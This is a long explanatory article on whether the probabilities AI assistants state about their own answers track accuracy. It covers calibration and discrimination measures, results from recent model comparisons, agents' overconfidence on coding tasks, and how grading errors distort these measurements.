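# Self-reported confidence as a reliability signal in AI assistants

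## What would make an assistant's stated confidence reliable?

An AI assistant based on a large language model can report, with each answer, a probability that the answer is right. Researchers call this stated, self-reported or verbalized confidence, and the assistant may also express it in words such as "certain" or "unsure". Software can use it to decide whether to show the answer, hold it back, pass it to a member of staff, or carry out what it recommends. These uses assume that answers given with higher confidence are more likely to be right, which is true for some models on some tasks but not for others.

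For example, a customer might tell an online shop's support assistant that a parcel arrived broken. The assistant reads the message and the shop's returns policy, concludes that a refund is due, and reports a confidence of 0.95. The shop's software issues refunds without human review whenever the confidence exceeds 0.90, so it refunds the customer. The software's only evidence that the decision was sound came from the model that made the decision.

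The 0.90 is a guard threshold, the confidence below which a system withholds, checks or hands over an answer or action. A shop that distrusts the assistant's raw confidence can correct it before applying the threshold. A calibration multiplier scales each new confidence score, usually by past accuracy divided by past mean confidence. A clamp keeps the multiplier, the corrected score or both within a fixed range. Confidence inflation is a rise in stated or corrected confidence without a matching rise in accuracy, which puts more of the shop's undeserved refunds above 0.90.

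### Three places to get a number

Stated confidence is the easiest reliability signal to obtain. The developer adds a line to the prompt asking for the probability, from 0 to 1, that the answer is correct, and the software reads the reply. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), lists this method as needing only the model's text output and costing about as much as a single run.

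Token probability comes from the model's own computation. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording. The shop cares more about the decision, and "Refund the customer" and "Yes, a refund is due" split the probability between them even though they express the same decision. A long answer also gets a lower product than a short one simply because more probabilities are multiplied. One way around these problems is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the token "True". Both methods need only a single run, but the provider has to expose the probabilities, which developers call logprobs because services return them as logarithms.

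Many commercial services do not expose token probabilities (logprobs). Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page, which documents an interface to its Claude models, lists the request for logprobs as "Ignored" and the matching response field as always empty. Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI's o-series lists logprobs among the parameters that reasoning models (models that write out long intermediate working before they answer) do not support. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message to the same effect for the GPT-5 series. Availability can also depend on settings. In the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another user could get token probabilities from those models with reasoning switched off, but got an empty list again when requesting output in a fixed data format. Forum posts are weak evidence of what a service does today, but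 they show that developers cannot count on having this signal.

Confidence can also be measured from the model's text alone, by checking how often repeated answers agree. The software asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the sampling, and takes the share of runs that gave the most common answer. If the model grants the refund in eight of ten runs, the confidence is 0.8. Ten runs cost roughly ten times as much as one, and on Anthropic's compatible interface they also take ten requests, since each request returns exactly one answer. Matching answers are easy to count for a yes-or-no refund, but for free text the software must first group answers that mean the same thing. If the model makes the same mistake on every run, the confidence is 1.0 even though the answer is wrong.

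*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared three confidence signals in five small open models from the Qwen2.5 family, using factual questions and mathematics problems. The signals were stated confidence, agreement among ten sampled answers, and the output of probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activations. Raw stated confidence was nearly uncorrelated with the other two. Developers therefore can't treat the signals as interchangeable and pick the least expensive to run, and they need a way to judge which is better.

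### What the measures measure

The reliability of stated confidence depends on two properties, calibration and discrimination, and an assistant can have one without the other. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and frequency of success, so that 80% of the answers given a confidence of 0.8 are right. If $c$ is the confidence and $z$ is the outcome, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, perfect calibration means that $\Pr(z=1 \mid c=p)=p$ for every value $p$ that the assistant reports. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of whether the values match the success rates. An assistant that reports 0.31 on every right answer and 0.30 on every wrong one discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated.

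The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Analysts sort $N$ answers into bins of similar confidence. For each bin $b$, which holds $n_b$ answers, they take the gap between the share of right answers and the mean confidence, and then average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

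The best possible expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but a model can easily achieve it with confidence scores that don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the limiting case, a model that reports its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

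Discrimination has its own measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The name is forbidding but the quantity is simple. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random; AUROC is the chance that the right one carries the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(c_{\text{right}}>c_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_{\text{right}}=c_{\text{wrong}})$$

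A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means separation no better than chance. The value depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying them all by the same positive factor doesn't change it.

The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-z_i)^2$$

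It is also a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the probability it actually holds. Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the assistant reports $c$. The expected score is

$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=p(1-p)+(c-p)^2$$

The report $c$ affects only the last term, which is zero when $c=p$. With $p=0.7$, an honest report of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21, while an exaggerated 0.9 has 0.25. Some other reasonable-looking scores don't favor honest reports. If the penalty is the plain distance between $c$ and $z$ instead of its square, the honest 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.42 and a report of 1 has only 0.30, so an assistant that learned from this score would learn to exaggerate.

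### Two assistants, ten refunds each

Suppose the shop tests two assistants on ten refund requests each, and a careful reviewer finds that each decided seven correctly. Assistant A reports a confidence of 0.9 every time. Assistant B reports 0.9 on its seven correct decisions and 0.8 on its three wrong ones.

All of A's answers fall in one bin, with mean confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.7, so its ECE is 0.20. Its Brier score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25. Pairing each of the seven right answers with each of the three wrong ones gives 21 pairs, all tied in confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5.

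B's answers fall into two bins. The seven answers at 0.9 are all right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1. The three at 0.8 are all wrong, so the gap is 0.8. The ECE is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31, which is 50% higher than A's. The Brier score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.199. In all 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer has the higher confidence, so AUROC is 1.

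A is therefore the better assistant by ECE. But if the shop sets its threshold at 0.85, it issues all ten refunds with A, three of them in error. With B, it issues seven, all correct, and a member of staff reviews the other three.

The shop could try to repair A by scaling every 0.9 down to 0.7, since it knows that A is right 70% of the time. This removes the calibration error and improves the Brier score to 0.21. But AUROC stays at 0.5 because A's ten scores are still identical, so any threshold lets through either all of the answers or none of them.

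| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Refunds through a threshold of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 10, of which 3 in error |
| Assistant A, scaled to 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 | none |
| Assistant B | 0.31 | 0.199 | 1 | 7, none in error |

Past data can correct B's fault. Once the shop has learned that B is right when it reports 0.9 and wrong when it reports 0.8, it can relabel the two values and have both calibration and discrimination. The shop needs that data because a threshold of 0.75 would have let B's three errors through as well. Relabelling can't help A, because its numbers don't distinguish one case from another.

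A standard way of splitting the Brier score, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973, puts figures on the difference. The score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(\mathrm{conf}_k-\mathrm{acc}_k)^2-\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(\mathrm{acc}_k-\mathrm{acc})^2+\mathrm{acc}\,(1-\mathrm{acc})$$

Here $k$ runs over the distinct confidence values and $\mathrm{acc}$ is the overall accuracy. Reliability is the squared calibration error. Resolution measures how far the accuracy at each confidence value departs from the overall accuracy, so it is higher when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Uncertainty depends only on how often the assistant is right, and is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both assistants. A has reliability 0.04 and resolution 0, which gives a score of 0.25. B has a much worse reliability of 0.199, but its resolution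 of 0.21 is the largest possible and cancels the uncertainty term, so its score is 0.199. Scaling A's confidence removes the 0.04 and leaves 0.21, still slightly worse than B.

ECE depends on where the analyst draws the bins. If all of B's answers go in a single bin from 0.8 to 1.0, the mean confidence is 0.87 and the accuracy is 0.7, giving an ECE of 0.17, so B now has a lower ECE than A on the same ten answers. Lin and colleagues note that such choices can change the ranking of methods in published comparisons. Ten refunds are also too few to show that A is overconfident, because an assistant whose true accuracy is 0.9 will still get seven or fewer right out of ten about 7% of the time.

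### The same split in real models

Some real models behave much like Assistant A. When Ghosh and colleagues asked their models for a confidence score from 0 to 100, 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. When nearly all scores are that high, a threshold can do little to separate reliable answers from unreliable ones.

The researchers also asked the models for confidence in words, on a five-step scale from certain to no idea, and converted the words to probabilities. On the 842 test questions for which they had every signal, the models were right 28% of the time. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037, about half the 0.070 of agreement among sampled answers. Yet agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Assigning 0.28 to every question would give a Brier score of about 0.202. Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed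 near the average. After recalibration, it never went above 0.50 in nine of the ten combinations of model and task. The researchers had predicted that agreement would have the best ECE, and it did not, but judging the signals by ECE alone would have been misleading. These are small models from one family, the largest with seven billion parameters, and the result may not apply to the systems a shop would rent today. The researchers advise against routing answers on stated confidence alone.

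Correcting a weak signal after the fact can improve its calibration without making it much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) tested token entropy, a measure of how widely a model's probability spreads over the possible next tokens, on 790 questions. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from raw scores to probabilities, cut the ECE from 0.182 to 0.021. The Brier score fell only from 0.285 to 0.247, slightly better than the 0.25 that comes from reporting 0.5 for every answer on any set of questions. The AUROC was 0.599 before the correction, and a curve that keeps the scores in order can do little to raise it.

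Models like B also exist. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) tested open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GLM-4 families and found confidence that separated right answers from wrong ones well but had a high ECE. A high ECE is a better fault to have than poor separation, for the same reason that B was the better assistant.

Rewarding a model for good probabilities does not guarantee discrimination either. Wang and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward that subtracts the Brier score, the squared error of its stated confidence. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. The model kept choosing among a few high values and only changed how often it used each. A proper scoring rule determines which report is best, but a model that rarely states low confidence has little chance to learn when doing so would earn a higher reward.

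Whether stated confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones can depend on when the software asks for it. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its confidence on mathematics problems once before solving them and once after. Its AUROC was 0.500 beforehand, the same as assistant A's, and 0.791 afterwards. The gain was modest on factual recall questions, which take less working to answer.

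## Does stated confidence track accuracy in current models?

In most models tested in 2026, stated confidence carries some information about accuracy, but it is usually far too high on hard tasks. Both effects vary a lot in size between tests. Two models separated right from wrong trivia answers almost perfectly, while three coding agents did little better than chance when they judged finished software patches.

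### Findings up to 2024

Early studies were fairly encouraging. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that language models can often judge whether a proposed answer is true and can partly predict which questions they will get right. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that the stated confidence of assistants trained on human feedback was better calibrated than probabilities estimated from the models' output. But Xiong and colleagues (2024) compared many ways of asking models for their confidence and found that it was often too high, though less so in more capable models, and that agreement among repeated answers was a better signal. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) review this literature in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* and conclude that no single way of asking works best everywhere.

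Some of the disagreement over whether stated confidence is a better signal than token probability comes from how researchers measured token probability. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models with seven to nine billion parameters on four sets of questions, keeping each answer and its stated confidence fixed. Stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.702. The token probability of the same answers had an AUROC of 0.568 when measured after the bare question and 0.757 when measured after the prompt that had produced the answer. Which signal looks better therefore depends on the prompt used to measure token probability, which many papers don't report.

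### Fifteen models on the same questions

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions, asking each model every question three times. A quarter of the questions are spatial puzzles, a quarter are multi-step calculations, and a quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest concern facts that hardly anyone could know, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The researchers wrote the questions by hand and kept them private so that no model could have been trained on them. Each reply had to contain a letter from A to D and a probability from 0 to 100.

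Five of the 15 models had worse Brier scores than the baseline, a guesser who picks one of the four options at random and reports 25% confidence. The guesser's score is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875.

The baseline is hard to beat for a model of middling accuracy, so that result is less damning than it sounds. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 0.6 on every question scores 0.24, although it is perfectly calibrated and far more useful than the guesser. A fairer baseline is the score each model would get by reporting its overall accuracy on every question, which is accuracy × (1 − accuracy). The last column below gives this score, calculated from the published accuracies.

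| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score from always reporting own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning effort) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
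| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Of the five models below the baseline, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still gain something by varying their confidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 gain nothing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would do much better to report 55% on everything. (GPT-5 and the Gemini 2.5 models sometimes refused to answer, mostly on copyright grounds. The researchers counted a refusal as a random guess at 25%, which blurs those rows a little.)

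ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated, because Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview comes second to Claude Opus 4.6. But the two scores agree to three decimals and vary between runs by about 0.01, so this pair can't settle the matter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are better evidence. They were right almost equally often, and their Brier scores are 0.145 and 0.213. The tie at the top also conceals a difference, since Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview owes more of its score to being right and Claude Opus 4.6 owes more to lowering its confidence on the answers it gets wrong.

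Larger models usually did better than smaller ones of the same generation. The researchers say this held in every family, but in their results GPT-5 at low reasoning effort scored 0.141, worse than the smaller GPT-5 Mini (0.131) and GPT-5 Nano (0.133). These gaps are within the variation between runs. Newer models did not always do better, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last, behind both Gemini 2.5 models. The human comparison rests on one volunteer with internet access and a minute per question, so it is weak evidence about people in general.

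### Hard questions and easy ones

Much of the variation between tests comes from the difficulty of the questions. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, registered their analysis plan in advance and tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Mean confidence was 88% and mean accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident on logic problems from the American law-school admission test, where their accuracy averaged 58.6%. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

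Those sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built one, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. The model learns a person's sex and the age that the person has already reached, and guesses the age at death. It then states the probability that the guess falls within a given margin of the truth, which is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables supply the actual probability:

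$$p=\Pr(k-r\le y\le k+r \mid y\ge a,\ s)$$

Here $y$ is the age at death, $k$ the guess, $r$ the margin, $a$ the age already reached and $s$ the sex. The question is easy with a 20-year margin for a man who is already 80, and nearly hopeless with a one-year margin for someone whose sex is the only thing known. The prompt contains all the information needed to judge the difficulty.

With the one-year margin, the models' mean confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With the 20-year margin, mean confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence therefore rose by only 46 percentage points, while the true probability rose by 82. If the relationship is linear, the two would match at about 66%, and the models would be overconfident on harder questions and underconfident on easier ones.

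Psychologists have known about this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so when questions get harder, accuracy falls by more than confidence does. A test designer can therefore make the same model look overconfident by choosing hard questions or underconfident by choosing easy ones.

Overconfidence grew with difficulty much faster in some models than in others. Michael and colleagues measured this growth on a scale where a value near 1 means that confidence barely changes with difficulty and a value near 0 means that it closely tracks difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.053. The five reasoning models averaged 0.168 and the six others averaged 0.732, but the others include older and smaller models such as Claude Haiku 3 and Llama 3.1 8B, so the comparison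 doesn't show that reasoning caused the difference. The models may also have seen the life tables in training, which would make LifeEval an easier test of self-knowledge than most.

The widest gaps between stated confidence and accuracy come from small models on hard questions. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested five open models with three to eight billion parameters on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test with ten options per question, using several wordings of the prompt. The models answered 16% to 29% of the questions correctly, and their mean stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. It was also 25 to 60 points higher than the token probability of the same answers, so the token probabilities reflected some of the doubt that the stated confidence left out. Every model was still overconfident when asked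 for a percentage instead of a decimal.

On four easier tests, the same researchers found no consistent difference between the calibration error of stated confidence and that of token probability. This is only partly reassuring, because it compares the two signals with each other and both could be wrong. They also found that, with one prompt wording, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence in only 0.2% of its replies on a sentiment test, so a guard would almost always have no confidence value to compare with its threshold.

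Frontier models are overconfident too when the task is hard enough. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*). The model stated a probability for each and then attempted them all. The researchers removed problems that were already solved or not clearly stated, which left 87. The model's mean confidence on these was 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by reporting 50% every time.

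The ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 0.75 or higher and five of the other 70, so a mathematician with limited computing time would have benefited from starting with the highest-rated ones. This evidence is limited, though, because there were only nine successes and several share a method. The design also favors overconfidence, since a model that selects the problems it rates highest will tend to select ones it overrates.

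Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, provides calibration figures for several well-known models. Scale AI, which publishes a leaderboard for the exam, calculates them from the confidence that each model states. The measure is a root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares and takes the root. Large gaps therefore count for more than in ECE, and the two measures aren't directly comparable. A March 2026 copy of the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists these results:

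| | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83% |

A model that stated 90% confidence on every question would have a calibration error of 90 minus its accuracy. Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi K2.5 are within two points of that baseline. The error is nine or ten points lower than the baseline for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro, and six points higher for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for first place on ConfidenceBench, so good calibration on one test doesn't guarantee it on a harder one. Accuracy on the exam has risen since March, and Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* page listed Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% in August 2026. Higher accuracy leaves less room for overconfidence, but the calibration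 of newer models on this exam has to be measured separately.

### Agents that work over many steps

An agent is an assistant that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a search program, so its confidence has to cover the whole task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a test that requires changes across several files of real software. A second copy of each model, which could read the code but not the test results, estimated the chance of success before the work began, partway through, and after the patch was finished.

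| | Tasks solved | Mean confidence after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were far too confident, and the estimates they made after the work hardly separated good patches from bad ones. Estimates made before the work look slightly better, but the margins of error are wide and none of the differences is statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the reverse pattern on mathematics problems, where its confidence was much more informative after solving them than before.

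Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch misleads the reviewer. In one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the copy that saw only the task gave a 45% chance of success and named the setting the agent was likely to get wrong. The copy that saw the finished patch gave 82% because the logic looked sound, but the patch failed.

Confidence fell over the course of both successful and failed runs. Claude Opus 4.5's mean estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which is below its actual success rate. Its AUROC at that point was 0.52, so a system that stopped the agent when confidence fell would have been about as likely to stop a successful run as a failed one.

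Lin and colleagues also measured agents directly, using four models and runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps hid overconfidence late in the runs.

Good calibration at each step isn't enough to predict how often a model will finish a whole task. Suppose a task needs ten steps and each succeeds 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the whole task succeeds about 60% of the time. If the errors all fall in the same few runs, it succeeds 95% of the time, and if no two fall in the same run, only 50%. A developer would also need to know how the errors cluster, which confidence scores for each step don't show.

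### Scores bunched near the maximum

Gemini 3 Pro's confidence estimates before the coding tasks averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rate one task above another. Such bunching limits how well confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. If 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones share the same top score, AUROC can't exceed 0.56, even if the model orders the remaining answers perfectly.

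Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, found the same pattern in a more recent model. He gave six agents 41 questions about a synthetic archive of financial documents and ran each question three times. In the simpler condition, where the folder held only the documents the agent needed, GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence between 90 and 100 on all 123 answers, with a mean of 98.5, and was right on 82.9%. Its accuracy fell from 100% on questions that required two linked look-ups to two thirds on those that required five, but its confidence stayed in the same range.

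On an easier quiz, which asked for values read off charts, GPT-5.6 Sol's mean confidence was 97.9 and its accuracy was 97.1%. This close match alone doesn't show that the model is well calibrated, because a model that nearly always reports a number close to 98 will look calibrated on any quiz where it is right about 98% of the time, and overconfident where it is right less often.

Claude Fable 5 spread its confidence scores more widely on the same financial questions. It gave 97 answers a confidence of 90 or higher, and about 95% of these were right. Of the 20 answers between 80 and 89, 65% were right. A threshold of 90 would have held back 26 of its answers, including eight of its 13 errors, but none of GPT-5.6 Sol's 21 errors. Fable 5 also had the lower mean confidence (about 92) and the higher accuracy (89.4%), so software that picked the more confident of the two models would have picked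 the less accurate one.

When Sánchez gave the agents the full archive, so they had to find the relevant documents among many others, GPT-5.6 Sol still gave 118 of its 123 answers a confidence of 90 or higher, and 81% of those were right. Fable 5 gave six answers a confidence below 60, and only one of them was right.

These results come from a single author at a private company and from only 41 questions, so differences of a few points between models mean little. Sánchez also reports confidence in bands, which could hide differences within the top band. If GPT-5.6 Sol tended to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones within that band, a threshold of 98 or 99 might catch some errors, but a shop would have to test that on its own data.

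Rounding also makes ties more common. In the LifeEval test, 91.4% of confidence scores from non-reasoning models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% from reasoning models.

### Trivia questions, and the effect of rewording

The results are much better for short factual questions. In September 2026, Meyer and colleagues tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 questions from TriviaQA, a standard set of trivia questions, and dropped one whose answer is in dispute. Both models stated a confidence with each answer. DeepSeek Flash had an AUROC of 0.956 and an ECE of 0.029, and Claude Sonnet 5 had an AUROC of 0.937 and an ECE of 0.048.

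The test was easy for both models, which answered more than 90% of the questions correctly. That left only nine errors for DeepSeek Flash and eight for Claude Sonnet 5. With nine errors, moving one wrong answer from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top would lower AUROC by 0.11. The study is good evidence that stated confidence can work well on questions like these, but the exact values could easily change with another hundred questions.

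In Meyer and colleagues' study, agreement among repeated answers was a worse signal than stated confidence, with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790. Ghosh and colleagues had found agreement to be the better signal in small Qwen models, but they drew ten samples per question, while Meyer and colleagues drew three. All three extra samples repeated the original error in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine cases and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight.

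Meyer and colleagues then checked whether the wording of the confidence question matters. They showed each model its own answer and asked for the probability that it was true. They then asked about the same answer in two equivalent ways, once on a scale from 0 to 100 and once for the probability that the answer was wrong, which they subtracted from one. The scores moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. Depending on the model and the wording, 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8.

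If the online shop saw the same rate on 1,000 refund requests, rewording one line of the prompt would change the decision on 40 to 90 of them. This rate applies to confidence that a model reports when asked in a follow-up question, and scores stated along with the answer may be more or less stable. Claude Sonnet 5 ran with the provider's default sampling settings, so randomness may explain some of its changes. DeepSeek Flash ran with the randomness turned off and still had the highest rate, 9.1%.

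The same study includes a small test of longer text. DeepSeek Flash wrote 100 biographical claims and gave a confidence for each, and 88 could be checked against Wikipedia. Mean confidence was 0.919 for the claims that Wikipedia supported and 0.830 for those it contradicted. Wikipedia contradicted only five claims, one of which had a confidence of at least 0.90.

### Wrong labels in the tests

Grading errors account for some of the measured overconfidence. If the answer key is wrong, or the grading program fails to recognize a correct answer, the test records a confident error that the model never made. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and reports 95% confidence, but the grader wrongly rejects a tenth of its correct answers. Measured accuracy falls to 85.5%, and a perfectly calibrated model appears overconfident by 9.5 points.

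Grading errors can affect both measured accuracy and calibration. In the TriviaQA study, automatic matching gave accuracies of 86% and 88%. When the researchers read the answers marked wrong, they found some that were correct, such as "Hazell" where the key had "James Hazell". Correcting these errors raised accuracy to 90.9% and 91.9% and improved calibration. The researchers did not check the answers marked right, so their audit could only raise accuracy.

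Grading also affected Sánchez's headline figure. At first, 72% of the agents' wrong answers in the full archive had a stated confidence of 80 or more. But the grader had rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". After a provisional regrading, the share fell to about 50%, which still leaves many confident errors.

Karmakar and Chatterjee found a more extreme scoring error. Their program read only the first character of each reply, which worked until they asked the models to reason before answering. Replies then began with words such as "The" or "First", and measured accuracy on one science test fell from about 80% to 14%. Reading the final answer instead restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. Answer keys can also contain errors. In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the answers to the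 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam could be wrong. The exam's team partly replicated this finding and planned continuous revisions. Wrong answers in the key may therefore account for part of the calibration error measured on the exam.

### Rating its own answer or someone else's

In most of these tests, a model rates its confidence in an answer it has just produced. A guard may instead have the model estimate how likely a draft from another system or a person is to be right, which appears to be harder.

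Kim and Kang tested this by replacing the model's answer with one they chose and having the model write only the probability. Reinserting the model's own answer changed its stated confidence by at most 0.022, so the procedure itself had little effect. But stated confidence barely distinguished the correct answer from a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. It also tended to be higher for wrong answers the model itself had given, which fits other research in which chat models rated an answer higher when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's.

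Michael and colleagues included a test of the same kind, HaluEval, in which about half of the supplied answers are deliberately fabricated. The models were overconfident there too, because they gave the false answers too much credit.

Favoritism toward a model's own work explains only part of the overconfidence in coding agents. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than those of other models, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT-5.2-Codex's patches 19 points higher than its own. Kaddour and colleagues found overconfidence in every pairing, so having a different company's model check the patches would not have removed it.

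## What does the number reflect, and why can it climb when accuracy does not?

When the shop's assistant reports a confidence of 0.95, the number may reflect the model's readiness to stand by its decision more than the chance that the decision is right. The two often go together, but a model can be ready to stand by a wrong answer. Studies have also found that confidence climbs without a matching gain in accuracy when models debate each other. The evidence that this happens in ordinary conversation is thin and mixed. There is an argument that it happens during long reasoning, but no convincing measurement.

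### Readiness to stand by an answer

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested eight model configurations, four that answer immediately and four that reason first. Each model received three separate requests per question. It first answered the question. It then saw the question again with its own answer and rated how likely the answer was to be correct, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Finally, it saw the answer once more and chose either to commit to it, which would show it to a fictitious user, or to abstain, which would send the user "I don't know". The confidence request did not mention this later choice.

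Kumaran reasons that an estimate of correctness should predict the decision to commit only about as well as it predicts correctness. The decision–truth gap is the difference between the two:

$$\Delta=\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{decision}}-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The first term is the chance that a randomly drawn answer the model committed to had higher confidence than a randomly drawn answer it withheld.

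Stated confidence had an average gap of 0.16 across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating scale. Among the reasoning models, the gap was positive in 15 of 16 combinations. In the models that answer at once, token probability had an average gap of only 0.015 and separated right answers from wrong ones better than the ten-step scale did, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.53 to 0.65. In the reasoning models, stated confidence was the better signal in four of seven comparisons. Kumaran's explanation is that a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread over its working, so the probability of the final answer token reflects little of it.

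Ratings can predict an assistant's commitments better than its correctness even when they are only estimates of correctness, so the gap alone doesn't show that they reflect anything else. Suppose the shop's assistant rates each refund decision and commits whenever the rating is at least 0.7. Its ratings then predict its commitments perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. If the ratings are honest but poor estimates of correctness, with an AUROC of 0.6, the gap is 0.4.

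Kumaran tries to solve this problem by removing the part of stated confidence that token probability can predict. In the models that answer at once, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). When the part that stated confidence can predict was instead removed from token probability, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a component tied to commitment and not to correctness.

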